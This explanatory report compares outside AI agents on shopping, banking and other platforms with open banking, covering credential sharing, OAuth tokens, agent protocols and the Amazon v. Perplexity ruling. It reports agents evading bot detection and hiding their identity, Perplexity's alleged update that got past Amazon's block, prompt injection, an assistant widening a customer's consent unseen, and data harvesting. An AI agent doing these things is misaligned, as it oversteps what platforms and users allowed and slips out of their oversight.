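# Third-Party AI Agents and Access to Platforms: Lessons from Open Banking

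## AI agents, platforms and the comparison with open banking

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as buying goods, booking travel or sending messages. Much of this work happens on platforms, meaning shops, social networks, messaging services and banks where the user holds an account and the owner sets the rules. An agent made by a company other than the platform's owner is a third-party agent, or outside agent. Many platform owners restrict outside agents while building their own, and the companies involved now argue over passwords, permissions, fees and security. Banks have had much the same argument since about 2000 with the companies whose apps read their customers' accounts.

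A user might ask an outside AI agent to reorder a printer cartridge for under $40 from a large online retailer. The user has an account there with a delivery address, a saved card and past orders. The agent must find the right model in the order history, check today's price and place the order, all inside an account that the retailer runs. It can control the user's logged-in browser, hold the user's password or session, or use an interface that the retailer offers.

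### Three ways into the account

Controlling the user's browser takes the least preparation. The user has already signed in to the retailer's site on a laptop, so the agent can read the page, click through to past orders, put the cartridge in the basket and press the buy button. The user doesn't have to give the agent a password, because the browser already holds a cookie, a small file that the site placed there at login and uses to recognize the browser afterwards. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists browser plugins and direct control of a signed-in browser among the techniques that people now use.

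The retailer has trouble telling an agent's traffic from the customer's own. Websites used to spot automated visitors by signs such as impossibly fast requests, and most scrapers respected robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's programmatic visitors should not visit. An agent that works in a person's browser shows few of these signs. According to Pattison and colleagues, agents can even avoid the patterns of mouse movement and scrolling that gave away earlier bots.

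With a password or a session, an agent can work while the user's laptop is shut, because its browser usually runs on the agent maker's computers. A session is the period during which a site treats a browser as signed in. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, gained this ability on December 2, 2026. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the Dot asks to sign in to a site, the user checks the address and approves a saved login, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that the login comes from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password, a separate company's product. OpenAI says that when the login comes from 1Password, the password is not visible to the AI model.

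That is an improvement on typing a password into a chat window. 1Password (2026), which sells the alternative, calls handing over a credential "a common shortcut" and warns that the agent may save a copy that the user can no longer control. But hiding the password stops protecting the user after login, when the agent starts operating inside the account, as Vargas (2026) pointed out about a similar arrangement for Anthropic's agent Claude in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*.

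Once inside the user's account, the agent can do most of what the user can do, which may include reading years of orders, changing the delivery address or buying a $400 printer. The $40 limit on the cartridge exists only in the user's instruction and in any checks the agent's maker has added. The retailer doesn't know about the limit, so it cannot enforce it. The same is true when the agent operates the user's own browser.

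An API, short for application programming interface, lets one program request data or actions from another without going through web pages meant for people. If the retailer has an API for orders, the agent can request the user's last cartridge purchase, receive a product number and a price, for example $34, and send back an order for one. The agent uses an access token instead of a password. The token is a revocable digital key that lets a program do certain things in an account. The retailer then knows which agent sent the request. If the retailer has built its system to record spending limits, it can reject a $41 order that is over the limit, whatever mistake the agent made.

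A retailer can reject a consumer's AI agent. An API for agents exists only if the retailer builds one, and the retailer chooses what the API can do, who may connect and at what price. Some companies are trying to settle those terms jointly. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a consumer's agent should deal with a business's agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move "away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". She also conceded that adoption will probably be uneven, since some businesses are wary of giving up their customer relationships.

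### What consumer agents do, and for how many people

Meta released its own agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Muse browses the web, sends email and books travel. On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Osmonbekov reports from the same call that a quarter of those people use Muse daily, that shopping is the most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200. Buying the cartridge is therefore a small task by comparison.

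People who set up an agent do not necessarily rely on it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from the weeks after the launch, reports that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way each week. Zuckerberg's "quarter" implies about 2.5 million daily users. These figures measure different things, possibly on different dates, but they suggest that regular use in Muse's first weeks was in the low millions, well below the headline 10 million.

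OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2, it extended them to those paying $20 and made them available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes Dots as agents that browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, but does not report how many people use them. In the United States, $20 subscribers can also now use Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them.

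The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* show how much its Dot agents depend on other companies' systems. A Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, start a refund request. It might also watch several websites for apartments within a budget, or notice an increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Some of those companies would prefer that the Dot not succeed at these tasks. Other firms, including the startup Instinct, sell similar agents. 1Password says it is building sign-in tools for Muse, Claude, SpaceXSI's Grok Bot and Town's Townie.

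Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, from shopping on its site less than two weeks after Muse launched. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse altogether. Muse users began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" broke conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (The News International, 2026) reported Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that the agent cannot see login details or card information. Amazon had already sued Perplexity, another maker of AI agents, over shopping in customers' accounts.

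Meta is on both sides of this dispute. Muse is an outside agent on Amazon but would be the platform's own agent on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Pattison and colleagues list WhatsApp among the platforms whose terms of service restrict automated access. A company's view of outside agents may well depend on whether it owns the platform.

### Why people compare agents with open banking

Open banking lets customers share their bank account data with outside firms and, in some countries, have those firms start payments for them. From about 2000, apps got this data by screen scraping, which means logging in with the customer's password and copying what the pages show. The EU adopted a directive in 2015 that required banks to give outside firms access. It took effect in 2018, when the UK's own mandate also began. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its rule in October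 2024 (Lux and Zhao 2025, *Open Banking*) and began to reconsider it in 2025.

The parties in open banking are fairly similar to those in agent access to platforms. In banking, a customer asks a budgeting app to read an account at a bank. In the errand above, a user asks an agent to place an order in an account at a retailer. In both cases, a user authorizes a third party to enter an account that another firm controls, and that firm has its own reasons to keep the third party out. A bank that also sells loans may lose business to an app that shows its customers a cheaper loan. A retailer that sells advertising next to its search results earns no advertising revenue from an agent that goes straight to a $34 cartridge. Bishop describes the dispute between Amazon and Meta as part of a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

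The provider of a third-party agent also has commercial interests. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov notes that agents like Muse could give Meta more influence over which sellers consumers find. A user who asks Muse to buy a cartridge may be exchanging one company's commercial preferences for another's.

Banking also had intermediaries. Data aggregators such as Plaid connect many apps to many banks, so each app does not need its own link to each bank. Plaid is also involved in the newer dispute. Muse uses Plaid's connector when it makes purchases, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Zuckerberg said Plaid had told Meta that it had never seen such activity from any other service.

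Banks and retailers can object to third-party access on security grounds, which are more respectable than lost sales. A shared password exposes the whole account, whether a budgeting app or an AI agent holds it. Password sharing still spread widely in banking. Lux and Zhao cite an industry estimate that 60 to 85 million Americans used services that relied on screen scraping in 2020, about two decades after it began. Muse reached 10 million people in six weeks, so companies and regulators have much less time to agree on a safer way to grant access.

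The two disputes have now merged at American banks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October, relying largely on unnamed sources, that major banks were finding outside AI agents in customer accounts. The customer had usually given the agent permission and a login, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks could not tell whether the user had authorized an agent or whether it was following the user's instructions. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, though its spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restrict outside agents.

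Mills found that most banks have authorized or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent look at an account without acting in it. Banks already give such access to budgeting apps like Quicken, and it suits an agent that only has to report a balance. The equivalent at the retailer would let the agent look up the cartridge and its price but leave the user to place the order.

Steve Boms of FDATA North America connects open banking to AI agents in *RegFi Episode 106*, a podcast episode from the law firm Orrick. He discusses the unsettled future of the American open banking rule and the debate over fees for data, then turns to how existing law might apply once AI acts as a consumer's agent. Pattison and colleagues write about the web more broadly. They argue that the main limits on agents are no longer technical, and that what agents can do for people will depend largely on whether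 platforms give them access. They think a user who is entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent.

Suppose the retailer blocks outside agents from controlling browsers and from using customers' passwords. It may have good security reasons for both decisions. Suppose it also builds a safe ordering API with spending limits, but connects only its own agent. Then only the retailer's software can reorder the cartridge automatically for the user. Will dominant platforms reserve safe, limited access for their own agents, and should the law allow them to?

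## Shared passwords and limited permissions

Early budgeting apps used their customers' bank passwords because banks had built websites for people but no way for other companies' software to connect. American banks and apps took most of two decades to agree on a better method, the access token. Most proposals for giving AI agents access to accounts build on these tokens.

### How screen scraping works

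Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to sort a month of spending into categories. The customer enters their bank username and password into the app, which passes them to a data aggregator. The aggregator's software logs in to the bank's website as the customer and copies the transactions page. The aggregator keeps the password so that its software can return the next day for new transactions.

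The app needs one month of transactions, but the password often also allows transfers to other people, and nothing at the bank's end limits the aggregator to reading the account. Storing the passwords is also dangerous, because a thief who breaks into one aggregator could get into accounts at many banks.

A customer who has given their bank password to three apps can't cut off just one of them. Changing the password cuts off all three, and the customer must then give the new password to the two apps they still want. The bank can't do much to help, because an app and a thief would both log in with a correct username and password from an unfamiliar computer. If the bank blocks such logins, its customers' apps stop working, and if it allows them, it may let in a thief. Scraping was also unreliable. *Alkami integrates Yodlee via FDX API to cut scraping* (Bacudo, 2026) mentions unstable connections,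 repeated login failures and support problems for banks.

Banks complained about scraping and consumers filed class-action lawsuits over it, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. In the best-known suit, filed in federal court in California in 2020, people who had linked their accounts through Plaid alleged that its login forms imitated their banks' pages and that it collected more data than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing and settled for $58 million, and the court gave final approval in 2022. Plaid also agreed to delete some of the data, store less in future and explain its role to users more clearly. Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether Plaid had broken the law.

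### How an access token works

OAuth 2.0, a technical standard from 2012, sets out how an app gets an access token. With the same budgeting app, it works like this:

1. The customer picks a bank in the app, and the app sends the customer's browser to a page on the bank's own site. The request includes the app's identifier and the permissions it needs, which OAuth calls scopes, such as reading transactions.
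2. The customer logs in on the bank's page. The app never receives the password.
3. The bank lists the customer's accounts. The customer ticks the checking account, leaves out the savings account and agrees.
4. The bank sends the browser back to the app with a one-time code. The app's server then exchanges the code for an access token, directly with the bank's server, so the token itself doesn't pass through the browser.
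5. The app attaches the token to each request for data. The bank checks that the token is still valid and covers the data in question, and otherwise refuses.
6. When the customer has finished with the app, they turn it off in the bank's settings. The bank cancels that one token. The password and the other apps' tokens still work.

A thief who breaks into the app's servers now finds tokens instead of passwords. A basic token works for whoever holds it, as dasith.me's *Agentic IAM · Who's Calling?* points out, and a bank needs extensions to OAuth to tie a token to the company that received it. But a stolen token for reading one checking account can't move money, and the bank can cancel it without locking the customer out.

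In October 2018, JPMorgan Chase announced a private agreement to move Plaid onto tokens (JPMorgan Chase, 2018). Plaid would collect data through the bank's API without storing usernames and passwords. Customers would choose which accounts an app could use and could turn off access for each account and each app. Aggregators had to agree to "bank-like cybersecurity standards". The bank expected Plaid to start moving apps over in the first half of 2019.

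The bank was also blocking high-volume traffic from internet addresses it could not validate, so aggregators had a good reason to switch to the safer way of getting data. They also became more dependent on the bank, which in 2025 got Plaid to pay for the data.

The exact share of American connections that now use APIs is hard to determine. In 2025 a Plaid spokeswoman told American Banker that 80% of the company's data aggregation was "on or migrating to APIs", and that Plaid scraped only where a bank had no API. That figure covers one aggregator and includes unfinished migrations. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit whose roughly 200 members include banks, aggregators and app makers, writes the technical standard that many North American banks use. FDX's *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard* (2025) reports 114 million customer connections through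 APIs that follow the standard, up from 76 million a year earlier.

A year later, in April 2026, FDX (2026) was still using the figure of "more than 114 million". It may have repeated the old survey result, so the number is weak evidence about growth since then. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), from the same month, says that "a majority" of North American data-sharing connections use token-based APIs, but gives no percentage. Smaller institutions are still switching. Bacudo reported in June 2026 that Alkami, which supplies software to banks and credit unions, had just replaced scraping with tokens for its link to the aggregator Yodlee.

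These tokens mostly allow reading. FDX (2026), in a recap of its July webinar on AI, said that most North American banks have not built "write" access, which lets an app make payments or change an account, except for selected partners. *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (Sandle, 2026) reports that write access is also still to come in Canada, which named FDX as its technical standards body in November 2026. An agent that is supposed to pay a bill needs write access, unlike a budgeting app. If the bank offers no token for paying bills, the agent's remaining option is the customer's password.

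### Agents and the return of the password

In its April paper, FDX calls an agent that logs in with a customer's credentials "an agentic-era version of 'screen-scraping'". According to FDX, most bot-detection systems cannot tell an agent the customer authorized from any other bot.

In some ways the bank is worse off with agents than it was with scrapers. A scraper followed a fixed script, which its maker had to repair whenever the bank redesigned a page. An AI model can read the new page and carry on. The agent may also run on the customer's own laptop, so a bank that blocks high-volume traffic from unfamiliar addresses, as JPMorgan did in 2018, would probably miss it. FDX adds that in this case there may be no intermediary company for the bank to hold responsible. And while scrapers mostly copied data, an agent with the password can also send money.

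Some AI companies restrict their own products. FDX found in July that certain popular tools will not log in to a bank and collect transactions. Open-source tools still will, and banks told FDX that such traffic was rising and was harder to detect than older, larger-scale scraping. Reuters could not immediately verify Mills's October report that outside agents were in customer accounts, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

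JPMorgan's response resembles its 2018 policy. According to a spokesperson quoted in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), the bank does not allow agents that obtain customers' credentials but supports "customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers". Muse uses Plaid to let people share balances, transactions and investment holdings, which the bank's statement allows. EconoTimes reports that JPMorgan is also working on a safer way to support agents. Until it has one, Muse users can ask the agent what is in a JPMorgan account but can't have it pay anyone from that account.

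Charles Schwab, a large American broker, is following a similar plan. It blocks agents that sign in as customers, but it intends to let outside AI models look up balances and investment research through a controlled connection that does not permit transfers, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Scalable Capital, a German bank, already lets outside AI do more than read, but it limits which actions are possible. Hong writes that since August its customers can place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. They must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

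Online shops have no long-established equivalent of Plaid or the FDX standard. The retailer in the cartridge example would need to find out which agent is contacting it, whether the customer sent it and what the customer allowed it to do. Several groups have proposed ways to prove all three.

### Proving who the agent is and what it may do

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on it. Separate tokens identify the user and the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do for that user. The retailer can then check and record that the agent acts for that customer. The paper also proposes translating permissions that users give in ordinary language into access rules that a service can enforce and audit.

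Ordinary OAuth scopes are coarse. A scope may cover "payments" without specifying an amount, recipient or reason. Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance* recommends Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe permissions in much more detail and is already in use in the United Arab Emirates. In its example, an agent may move money out of a current account only when the balance is above £5,000. The example puts that rule in a plain-language prompt. A bank's server can't reliably enforce such a prompt, though it can compare a balance with a fixed number, and Nordic APIs concedes that a real version would need more structured data.

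Web Bot Auth deals only with the agent's identity. The agent's maker publishes a public key, and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature. In the implementation documented in mpp.dev's *mppx identity support*, each proof includes a fresh timestamp and a one-time number, which make it hard to copy and reuse a signed request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also indicates whether the agent is visiting to browse or to pay.

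Signatures like these would answer Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself, but they would not show that the customer had authorized anything. *draft bu agentproto security principal binding 01*, a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF in July 2026, treats an agent's identity, the authority delegated to it and the limits of that authority as separate claims that need separate evidence. An agent's maker may also hesitate to sign requests, because a retailer could use the signatures to identify the agent with certainty and block it.

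The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives AI models a common way to use outside data and tools. A company sets up an MCP server that offers particular functions, such as looking up an order, and an agent can call those functions but can't access the rest of the account. Schwab plans to use MCP for its connection. FDX notes that MCP relies on OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth, for authorization.

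A company can add its own checks at the MCP server. In *securing chatgpt apps*, a demonstration by the identity company Ping Identity, the user signs in and the server then checks every action ChatGPT attempts against company policy. The server obtains a separate token that works only for the system behind that action, and asks the user to approve a booking before it goes through. Ping Identity sells such controls, but its demonstration does show that a server can refuse individual calls even when ChatGPT has permission to call the function.

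Nordic APIs identifies a problem with using MCP when tokens depend on a customer's consent. OAuth usually requires a person to log in, and EU rules require customers to renew an app's access to their bank account every 180 days. An agent that works alone for months must therefore ask the customer to renew consent periodically. Nordic APIs suggests sending the approval request through a separate channel so that the customer does not have to repeat the whole redirect.

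### The cartridge order under the Personal Agent Protocol

Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service AI, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, on October 6, 2026. The protocol's website describes the current choice between blocking an agent and giving it the user's full access as "all or nothing". Meta and Sierra want companies and users to have options in between.

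poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide, sets out the steps of a visit under the first draft. For the printer cartridge they would go as follows. The agent fetches a file from a standard address on the retailer's website, which lists the available ways to connect and sign in. It can check as a guest whether a cartridge is in stock, but it needs the order history to find the right model. The user therefore signs in through OAuth on the retailer's own page and chooses between read-only and write access. Reading is enough to find last year's cartridge and see that it costs $34. To place the order, the agent needs write access.

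The user's $40 limit is not part of that sequence. The October draft offered only two permissions, read-only and write, and left finer limits for later, so the permission that covers a $34 cartridge would also cover a $400 printer. The retailer could ask the user to approve each purchase. The protocol's website gives a similar example, in which an agent needs the user's approval to book a hotel room. Requiring approval would let the user reject the printer, but the user would have to be available whenever the agent tried to buy something.

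A signed purchase mandate could include the limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in 2025, uses mandates, which Nordic APIs describes as credentials tied to a specific agent and action. A user who will be away can sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy one cartridge of a certain model for no more than $40. A user who is present can sign the exact basket and price. The agent presents the mandate with the order, and the retailer or payment company checks the signature and compares the terms. A $41 order fails even if the agent misreads the price or fails to apply the limit. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent similarly lets merchants and payment providers check that an agent is acting on an authenticated instruction from the consumer, according to FDX.

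The Personal Agent Protocol may acquire something of this kind. Version 1.0 came out in November, but signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on its list of future work, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The post also reports that every Shopify store now publishes the protocol's file automatically and that Muse looks for the file on every site it visits. But agents can't always use the published files. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) notes that the protocol went through four drafts in a month. The Korean post reports that three Shopify stores checked on November 17 all had files in the 0.4 format, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use.

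There are also many competing protocols. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) compares seven of them and predicts that some will merge or fade. One of them, Decagon's PACT, came out on the same day as the Personal Agent Protocol and also addresses customer consent. Even American banks and aggregators, which converged on a single main standard, have not finished moving to it.

### What AI adds to the problem

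In April 2026, FDX asked the industry how AI changes the sharing of financial data and received 30 submissions totaling more than 500 pages. It found that respondents broadly agreed on the problems. They diverged on solutions, according to *Agentic AI & Open Finance*, FDX's slides for the July webinar.

Consent is the deepest problem. A budgeting app's developer chooses its purpose, so the bank can match the app's permissions to it. A person may use the same AI assistant for budgeting today and for comparing mortgages tomorrow, and each task needs different data. FDX gives the example of an assistant with permission to read checking-account transactions for a budget. If the customer then asks whether they are paying too much for insurance, the assistant needs records outside its permission. It could ask for broad access at the start, but that defeats the purpose of limiting access. It could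 also ask again for every new task, but customers who see too many requests stop reading them.

FDX concedes that apps with several functions already had this problem and often requested more than a given customer needed. With an agent, however, nobody knows the full list of purposes when the customer first agrees. FDX also warns that agents may go back to passwords if APIs are too rigid for this kind of use. A bank that makes its permissions very narrow could therefore see more scraping.

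A customer might also let an assistant give consent. In another FDX example, the customer tells an assistant to connect a bank account to an app and "keep it connected". A year later, the assistant renews the permission on its own. Six months after that, the app requests access to investment accounts, and the assistant agrees because this seems to fit the customer's goals. The customer never sees a prompt. Rules such as the EU's 180-day renewal are meant to make a person reconsider, so they achieve little if software renews the permission.

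Data is also harder to trace once it has entered an AI system. A bank may have a contract with an app maker, but the app's agent may send transactions to a model run by another company, which may have no agreement with the bank. FDX calls this the third-hop problem. Developers can reduce it by having the agent ask the model how to categorize a merchant code without revealing the customer's transactions, or by using a model that runs on the customer's device. However, the bank may be unable to tell which design an app uses.

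Cancelling a token stops an app from receiving new data but does not delete the data it already has. This was true of older apps too, but ordinary apps store transactions as database records, which their makers can find and delete. An agent may have turned six months of spending into summaries and memories that it uses to answer later questions. FDX's respondents also asked whether companies might train models on the data, and whether deletion could then mean the same thing as before.

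They disagreed about whether agents need a new form of identification. Some argued that a bank's contracts with app makers already cover any agent those companies use, since an agent has no independent standing. Others wanted a signal identifying which agent acted and who operated it, so that banks could trace mistakes. The contract argument seems sound for an agent inside a registered app, but it doesn't help with an agent that a customer runs on a laptop with their own password, because no such contract exists.

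### Misuse within the permission

An agent can misuse its access even when its token defines that access precisely. FDX describes an agent with permission to read a checking account that begins to request the full transaction history every five minutes instead of once a day. Each request is permitted, but together they look like data harvesting, and a fixed limit on the number of requests may not catch them. The bank would have to monitor the pattern of requests and judge whether it fits what the customer wanted.

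The retailer would have the same difficulty with the cartridge. Suppose the token allows orders of up to $40 each. The agent can still buy a $39 cartridge that doesn't fit the printer, or order the right one ten times. It can choose a seller because it pays the agent's maker a commission. It can also mistake text planted in a product page for an instruction, a trick called prompt injection. In every case, the retailer would receive a valid token and an order within the limit.

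Tighter permissions would prevent some of these mistakes. A mandate for one cartridge of a named model would stop the agent from placing the second order or buying the wrong model, and a total monthly limit would cap the losses from unforeseen mistakes. But the user has to specify each restriction in advance, and a user who knows the exact product, seller and price could almost place the order themselves. As Neely (2026) expects in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, many users will accept whatever permissions the software recommends, which gives a good deal of power to the company that sets the defaults. Neely also observes that a protocol can establish who may enter an account without settling who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

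## Who is accessing the platform, the user or the agent's maker?

When an AI agent orders the printer cartridge, the purchase can be described as the customer buying it with the help of software, or as a technology company going into the customer's account and buying it. Much American law depends on which description a court accepts. Customers are allowed to enter their own accounts, so under the first description the retailer can complain mainly that the customer broke its terms of service. Under the second, it may be able to use an anti-hacking law to sue the agent's maker.

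In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered this question for the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a three-judge panel that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not. His reasoning depends heavily on how Comet works, so it may not protect agents with a different design, such as OpenAI's Dots.

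### The hacking statute and the cases before agents

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984, aiming it at intrusions into government computers and computers holding national security or financial data. Since 1996 it has covered any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes practically every server on the internet. Violations can be crimes, and a company can also sue if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. In a case like Amazon's, the company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed its computer, either had no authorization or exceeded it, and obtained information. Congress did not define "access" or "authorization", so courts have had to decide what they mean online.

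Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2008 it offered its users a reward for inviting friends and had invitations sent through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the letter. The users' permission might have been enough before then, but it did not override Facebook's objection.

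The judges in that case imagined a woman who lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box. If the friend arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, the bank can throw him out even though he has her key and her consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as letting a platform revoke a third party's access even when users voluntarily shared their credentials. In the cartridge example, the rule looks bad for the agent's maker, because the user's permission no longer helps if the agent keeps shopping after the retailer objects in writing.

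Two later decisions narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database and his bad motive did not change that. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer, such as files or folders, that are off limits to them. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company had copied public LinkedIn profiles to analyze employers' workforces. The Ninth Circuit concluded that copying pages open to anyone was probably not access "without authorization", even after LinkedIn had objected.

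Neither decision is much help to an agent that needs the customer's order history and saved card, since both are behind a password. hiQ also later lost under contract law. The trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute began before Comet existed. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint says it started in November 2024, when Perplexity's Buy with Pro tool was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In its later cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that customers could have had trouble returning these purchases. Amazon also wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

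In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Like Chrome, Comet runs on the user's own computer. Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store that August and put up a technical barrier on the 19th. Amazon alleged that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past the barrier, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

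Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had turned on the Assistant. With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still let the same customer shop without it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon's first successful block.

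Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and a similar California statute, and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out during the case. Perplexity answered that customers' login details stayed on their devices and never reached its servers. It also accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

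Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, after indicating that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The time Amazon's employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet cost more than the required $5,000 in losses. The order never took effect, because Chesney paused it for seven days and the appeals court then suspended it.

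Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who follows scraping cases, called the decision "a shockingly poor effort", and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) repeats that judgment. It seems harsh. Chesney's order was short and skipped over what "access" means, but *Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit had never overruled, had skipped over it too. In both cases the users had agreed, the platform had objected and the outside company had carried on.

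### How the appeals court decided it

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", as quoted by Stockopedia. He considered one in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity itself goes in.

The panel's decision of August 4 depended on how information moves through Comet. When the customer asks for a cartridge, the browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step, such as clicking on past orders, and send an instruction back to the customer's computer. The browser then makes the next request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

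Smith reasoned that the Assistant cannot be the one that accesses Amazon, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word refers to people and companies, and the Assistant is neither, however advanced it may be. Smith then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to get in. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system, and Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not by themselves amount to entry, and that it was the customer who entered, with the Assistant's help.

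Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, its customers might be guilty of aiding the crime by asking for a cartridge, and he doubted that Congress meant to expose them to prosecution. California's statute defines access more broadly, but it also concerns the person who gains access or causes it, so Amazon's California claim was likely to fail for the same reason.

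Smith's treatment of *Power Ventures* is thin. He wrote that the cases differ "in several respects" but explained only one. In 2016 the court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on authorization. Smith conceded that the older opinion implied that Power had gained access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* draws a more satisfying distinction, that Power's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. This may well be the best way to reconcile the two cases, but Smith did not quite put it that way.

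The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which it also found to be an imperfect comparison. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded what Facebook sent to users as they browsed normally, and a trial judge declined to call that access. The Assistant does more than record, since it clicks and buys.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose description of Comet the panel adopted, welcomed the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Users do start the Assistant and give it a task, but it is less obvious that they operate it when Perplexity's servers choose the individual clicks. Amazon had argued that choosing the clicks made the actions Perplexity's own. Smith answered that, on this record, Perplexity's instructions were not enough to show that the company itself gained entry. He expressly left open whether a company might control an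 agent so closely that the company does gain entry.

### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case then continued in the trial court. The panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Its decision binds federal trial courts only in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers.

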